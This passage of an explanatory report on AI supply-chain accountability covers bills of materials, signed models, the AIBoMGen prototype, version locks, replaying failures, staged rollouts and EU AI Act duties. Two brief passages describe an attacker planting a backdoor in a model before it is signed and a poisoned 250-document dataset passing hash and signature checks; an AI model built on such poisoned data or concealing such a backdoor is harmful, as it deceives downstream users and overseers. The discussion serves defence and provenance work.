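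Cesarano and Monperrus propose that companies exchange signed statements about what their components depend on, worded to protect trade secrets. Existing formats for such statements assume that each product has one parent and that repeating a step gives the same result. These assumptions don't fit merged or distilled models. Companies would also have to agree on who must disclose what. Some would rather disclose nothing, because a data licence forbids it or disclosure could expose them to lawsuits. Cesarano and Monperrus expect that contracts or regulation will have to require some disclosure.

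Developers also need to keep the record while they train the model, because repeating a training run produces different weights and so cannot recover a lost record. A programmer who loses the build log of an ordinary program can often rebuild the program and get a new log.

Few developers keep these files. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, attribute this to the manual work, immature tools and competing formats. They cite a 2024 survey by Stalnaker and others in which only about half of the respondents were familiar with bills of materials for ordinary software, which are simpler and older than those for AI. Actual use is presumably lower than familiarity, and lower still for AI.

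In a simulated research environment, Radanliev and colleagues reduced manual oversight by 63 percent with software agents that inspect a job and write its bill of materials. But they cite studies in which different tools for writing bills of materials for ordinary software produced different lists from the same input. Whether an engineer finds a faulty package in such a list could therefore depend on which tool the supplier used.

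### Signatures and records of training

A bill of materials can be wrong, and a supplier can send a different file from the one listed. To guard against this, the supplier can sign the model's hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has altered it since. If an attacker replaces the model on a download site, the check fails.

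A valid signature doesn't show that the model is sound. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who controls a supplier's training computers and plants a backdoor before the supplier signs the model, so every signature is genuine. Similarly, malicious versions of LiteLLM went out under the project's own publishing credentials.

An outsider can catch this kind of tampering in ordinary software by rebuilding the program from its source code and comparing hashes. Training doesn't repeat exactly, but many of the steps around it do, such as preparing the data, compressing the finished weights and converting the file. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest that outsiders repeat those steps and compare hashes, so that only the training itself has to be taken on trust. They also mention that special hardware could verify the training procedure that ran on it, or an outsider could repeat the training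 and check that the result falls within normal variation. Neither method yet works at the scale of the largest models, and repeating the training would probably miss a well-hidden backdoor.

AIBoMGen, an open-source prototype from Ghent University and the research centre imec, takes another approach. A third party runs the training and writes the record, so nobody has to rely on the developer's account:

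1. An engineer uploads a dataset, a model and settings such as the number of passes through the data. The engineer cannot upload code.
2. The platform trains the model in a container, an environment sealed off from the rest of the machine, and notes the software and settings.
3. It hashes the inputs and outputs, signs a record that links them, and produces a signed bill of materials.
4. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signatures and compare a dataset or model with its recorded hash.

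The ban on uploaded code makes the record trustworthy, because code that ran during training could falsify it. The ban also excludes most serious projects. The prototype handles only classification and regression, from tables or images, using one programming framework.

Vandendriessche and colleagues measured how much time record-keeping added to training. Training took between 13 and 231 seconds, depending on the number of passes. Record-keeping added about 0.4 seconds to each job, or about 3 percent for the shortest jobs and 0.2 percent for the longest. These were small jobs on one consumer-grade computer, and hashing a bigger dataset takes longer, but the added time should remain small compared with the time it takes to train a large model.

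Their evaluation of security is much weaker evidence. They list possible attacks and explain which defence should stop each one, but they report no trials in which somebody tried to tamper with a file. They also acknowledge that poisoned or biased data will pass if its format is valid. A dataset containing the 250 documents from Souly and colleagues' experiment would get a correct hash and a genuine signature.

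Once someone discovered the poison by other means, the platform's operator could search the records for the dataset's hash and list every model trained on it on the platform, which nobody could do for LAION-5B. The list would leave out models derived from these, because AIBoMGen does not yet link a model's bill of materials to those of its descendants.

### Locking versions that work together

Programmers record a program's exact package versions in a lock file. Cesarano and Monperrus propose an equivalent for whole AI systems that would list the versions of the model, adapter, retrieval index, prompt and filters, and the rules for which of them must match.

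For example, a lock might record that adapter 7 requires base model 3.1 and that the document index of 2 May requires embedding model 5. If a developer installs embedding model 6, a program that checks the lock will show an error message and will not start until someone rebuilds the index. Without this check, the outdated index would fail silently.

It does so only for dependencies that somebody has noticed and written down. The sepsis model depended on how the old speech-to-text model spelled certain terms, and nobody would have thought to list that. Version numbers are also less informative for models than for ordinary software, where they often indicate whether an update is compatible with the previous version. A model update may be compatible for one customer but not for another, depending on their inputs.

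A customer cannot enforce a lock on a model that the supplier runs. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, enforcement requires either a local copy or a neutral registry whose history the supplier can't rewrite. This favors models with downloadable weights, which a customer can archive. For other models, they suggest contracts in which the supplier commits to a particular version and provides cryptographic evidence of what it is running. A large customer might obtain such terms, but a small one probably couldn't.

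### Tagging responses and replaying a failure

An engineer investigating a bad answer needs to know which versions produced it, but a lock shows only which versions should be running. Cesarano and Monperrus propose that the system attach the versions used to every response. Operators could then monitor the tagged responses for shifts in length, refusal rate, or the documents retrieved. They report that mainstream software for running models offers neither the tags nor this monitoring.

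Tags could help explain why their question-answering system got worse during two weeks with three changes. Suppose that the developers rebuilt the document index with a new embedding model on day 1, tightened a safety filter on day 5 and edited the prompt on day 9. Staff grade a sample of answers every day. The share of good answers stays close to 90 percent until day 9, then falls to about 73 percent. The tags show that the bad answers came from the new prompt, so the developers suspect it.

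But users never saw the new prompt with the old filter, so the tags can't show how that pairing would have performed. To find out, the developers replay 400 questions from before the changes, all with known correct answers, using all eight combinations of old and new versions. They switch the index and its embedding model together. The results here are invented.

| Index | Filter | Prompt | Good answers |
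|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 90% |
| New | Old | Old | 89% |
| Old | New | Old | 89% |
| New | New | Old | 88% |
| Old | Old | New | 90% |
| New | Old | New | 89% |
| Old | New | New | 74% |
| New | New | New | 73% |

The new index changes the score by about one point, which could easily be chance with 400 questions. The new prompt does no harm with the old filter, and the new filter does little harm with the old prompt, but together they lower the score by about 15 points. After seeing this, the developers read the blocked answers. The new prompt tells the model to quote its sources, and the new filter blocks any answer that contains a phone number, including the numbers printed at the foot of many company documents.

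Restoring the old prompt would have ended the failure on day 9 and is a sensible first step, but it would also have left the developers believing the prompt was bad. After the replay, they can keep both changes and adjust the filter to ignore those phone numbers.

Replaying every combination is practical only for a few changes, since ten changes give 1,024 combinations. It also requires all the old versions. If one change was an update to a supplier's model and the supplier has retired the old version, the developers can run only half of the combinations. They also need permission to store and reuse people's questions.

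### Releasing updates in stages

Developers can avoid some of these puzzles by making one change at a time and giving it to a small share of users first. A bad change then harms fewer people, and the developers can withdraw it. Ordinary software needs the same precautions. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted travel for millions of people.

A staged release protects a minority of users only if someone measures results for that minority. Suppose the speech-to-text company tries its update on 10,000 dictations, 200 of them by doctors whose accents the new model handles badly. The old model makes mistakes in 5 percent of dictations from both these doctors and the others, or 500 in total. The new one makes mistakes in 4 percent of the other doctors' dictations and 15 percent of the affected doctors', or 392 + 30 = 422 in total. Because the total fell,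 the company releases the update to everyone, even though the affected doctors now get three times as many mistakes.

Some companies let software control the stages. Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues (2021), in *On Misbehaviour and Fault Tolerance in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed five experienced software architects at Finnish companies in October 2020, for about two hours each. Two of them preferred a multi-armed bandit to other forms of redundancy. In this arrangement, several models run side by side, and the system sends more inputs to whichever has performed best so far. A new model starts with a small share, which grows if the model does well and shrinks if it does badly.

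A bandit suits a website that recommends videos, where a click soon shows whether a recommendation worked. The architects thought it less suitable for medical devices, which must give the best results immediately. A bandit that chose by average accuracy would also have favoured the harmful speech-to-text update.

### What the architects used, and what they avoided

The five architects thought a spare model could help if the main one returned nothing, or if the system could recognise a bad output. This agrees with switching theory, in which a spare is little help against a silent failure. They saw extra copies of the same model as protection against problems with the machines it runs on. Four of the five had seen models vote, but usually inside one sealed component where the separate votes weren't visible. Without those votes, an engineer can't tell which model disagreed and use that to locate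 a fault.

The practitioners also described precautions that took less effort. One had used a default output, such as the most popular items when a recommendation system returned nothing acceptable. All five brought up monitoring the overall pattern of inputs, which was not on the researchers' list of techniques. Monitoring the pattern of outputs can also reveal a failure, even when nobody knows the correct decision in any single case. If a program that used to approve half of all loan applications suddenly approves all of them, something is probably wrong.

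Some of the faults the architects had met were in the connections around a model. On one platform, every user received the predictions meant for the previous user. The model was working correctly, so testing it alone would not have found the fault. The architects also said that a team may not notice a problem until the product has been running for some time and revenue has not risen, especially when each feature works on its own and the problem comes from how the features interact.

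The main objection to spare models was cost. Maintaining even one model can take continuous work, and many companies, especially new ones, can't afford several. Customers seldom asked for spare models, and raising the subject early in a project could frighten them. Data scientists and software engineers also tended to work separately, and each group knew too little about the other's part of the system.

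These interviews explain why companies might neglect fault tolerance, but five people recruited through the researchers' existing contacts can't show how common any practice is. The interviews also took place before most companies were building products on large language models from outside suppliers. A company that rents its models can now add a second one without paying to train it, so the objection about cost may be weaker.

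### Keeping a second supplier ready

Renting a second model is easy, but having it ready to take over is harder because developers write prompts to suit one model's behaviour, base their tests on its typical outputs and design filters around the requests it refuses. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) add in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that changing providers can mean retraining models and staff and rebuilding parts of the product. Switching is even more expensive when suppliers bundle a model with analysis and development tools.

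A standby therefore needs its own prompts, filters and test results, locked together as a set. The operator could continuously send it a small share of real requests to check that the set still works and to compare it with the main model. The operator would pay for this every month, mostly without needing the standby. The expense is easiest to justify as protection against outages, because a standby may share the main model's errors.

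### Who can repair a fault, and who wants to

Records and spare parts don't help if the company that can make a repair has no incentive to do so. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues examine this problem by considering their hospital example in three kinds of market. In a *vertically integrated* market, one firm supplies the patient records, the speech-to-text model and the sepsis model, and competes with other firms that do the same. In a *horizontally integrated* market, one firm supplies all the models, while the records company is independent. In an *open* market, many small firms compete to supply each part.

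| Market | Can the hospital stop the harm? | Can anyone repair the cause? | Can the hospital get compensation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertically integrated | Only by dropping a bundle or changing its whole system, at high cost | Yes, if the firm gives it priority | It has little information, but can compare the firm with rivals |
| Horizontally integrated | Only by giving up both models | Yes, but it may take many complaints or a regulator | It has little bargaining power |
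| Open | Yes, by changing its sepsis supplier, though the new model may read the same faulty notes | Perhaps not, because the firms may not know about one another | It has bargaining power, but may be unable to prove who was at fault |

An integrated firm is best placed to make the repair. It knows about every product in the chain and can run an A/B test, in which some hospitals get the old speech-to-text model and others the new one. If the sepsis scores are worse with the new model, the firm can withdraw it without first identifying which words it transcribes wrongly. It can then correct the shared model once, for all its customers. It also bears much of the cost of both failures and repairs, so it has some reason to test updates across the whole chain before release.

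OpenAI's quick withdrawal of its GPT-4o update shows how useful central control can be, but finding the cause of a failure may still be slow, as it was with the faults at Anthropic.

An integrated firm decides which of its customers' problems to fix first. The speech-to-text update helps most doctors and harms a few, so a firm weighing all its customers may postpone a fix. It can blame the way a hospital uses the product, and the hospital has no access to the evidence that would show whether this is true. Switching to another firm is expensive, and the hospital may be unable to reject one feature of a bundle. If all the firm's products are built on one underlying model, they may also share that model's errors.

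In the open market, the hospital can easily leave a supplier, and suppliers that want to keep customers are more likely to offer refunds and agree on common standards. Hopkins and colleagues doubt that anyone there could run an A/B test, because no firm controls both models. This seems slightly too pessimistic. If someone at the hospital suspected the dictation, the hospital could test the speech-to-text model without any supplier's help. It could ask some of its doctors to type their notes for a month and compare the resulting sepsis scores with those from dictated notes.

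Unlike the other two, the horizontally integrated market has the advantage of an independent records company that could give an early warning if it had a reason to.

The comparison draws on economic and organisational theory and includes no interviews or data on actual repairs. Its most useful point is that the party able to repair a fault tends not to be the one with the power to demand a repair. More modular technology would make it easier for a hospital to switch suppliers, but wouldn't give it the supplier's test results.

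### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require some suppliers to share information. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, covers *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes hiring tools and some safety components of regulated products. The company that provides such a system must have a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool, service or component in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply with the Act.

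A second duty applies when a company turns another provider's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by giving it a new purpose. The original provider must then tell the company about known limitations and failure modes, hand over technical documentation and give it access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

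Both rules leave gaps. The paragraph on written agreements does not mention notice of updates or continued access to old versions, so customers would have to negotiate for these. It exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose AI models, and this exemption probably covers many public datasets. It also assumes that the parties know each other. In the hospital example, the speech-to-text company supplies the hospital and may have no agreement with the sepsis company. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from the regulation think tank CERRE, notes that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles defined in the Act.

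Article 20 requires the provider of a high-risk system that breaks the rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and to inform the organisations that distribute and use it. The provider can inform them only if it has records of who they are.

These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July 2026, amended the Act partly because technical standards were late. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

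| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| New bans on systems that generate sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The rules for general-purpose models already require their makers to keep documentation for companies that build on the models, with exceptions for some open-source models. The new bans also require providers to correct faults. Under the recitals of the amending regulation, a provider breaks the ban if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lacks reasonable measures, such as cleaning the training data, to prevent this and to correct reported misuse. The recitals also allow for how the provider released the system, including as open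 source, so a developer whose model other people have already copied may have to do less to correct it.
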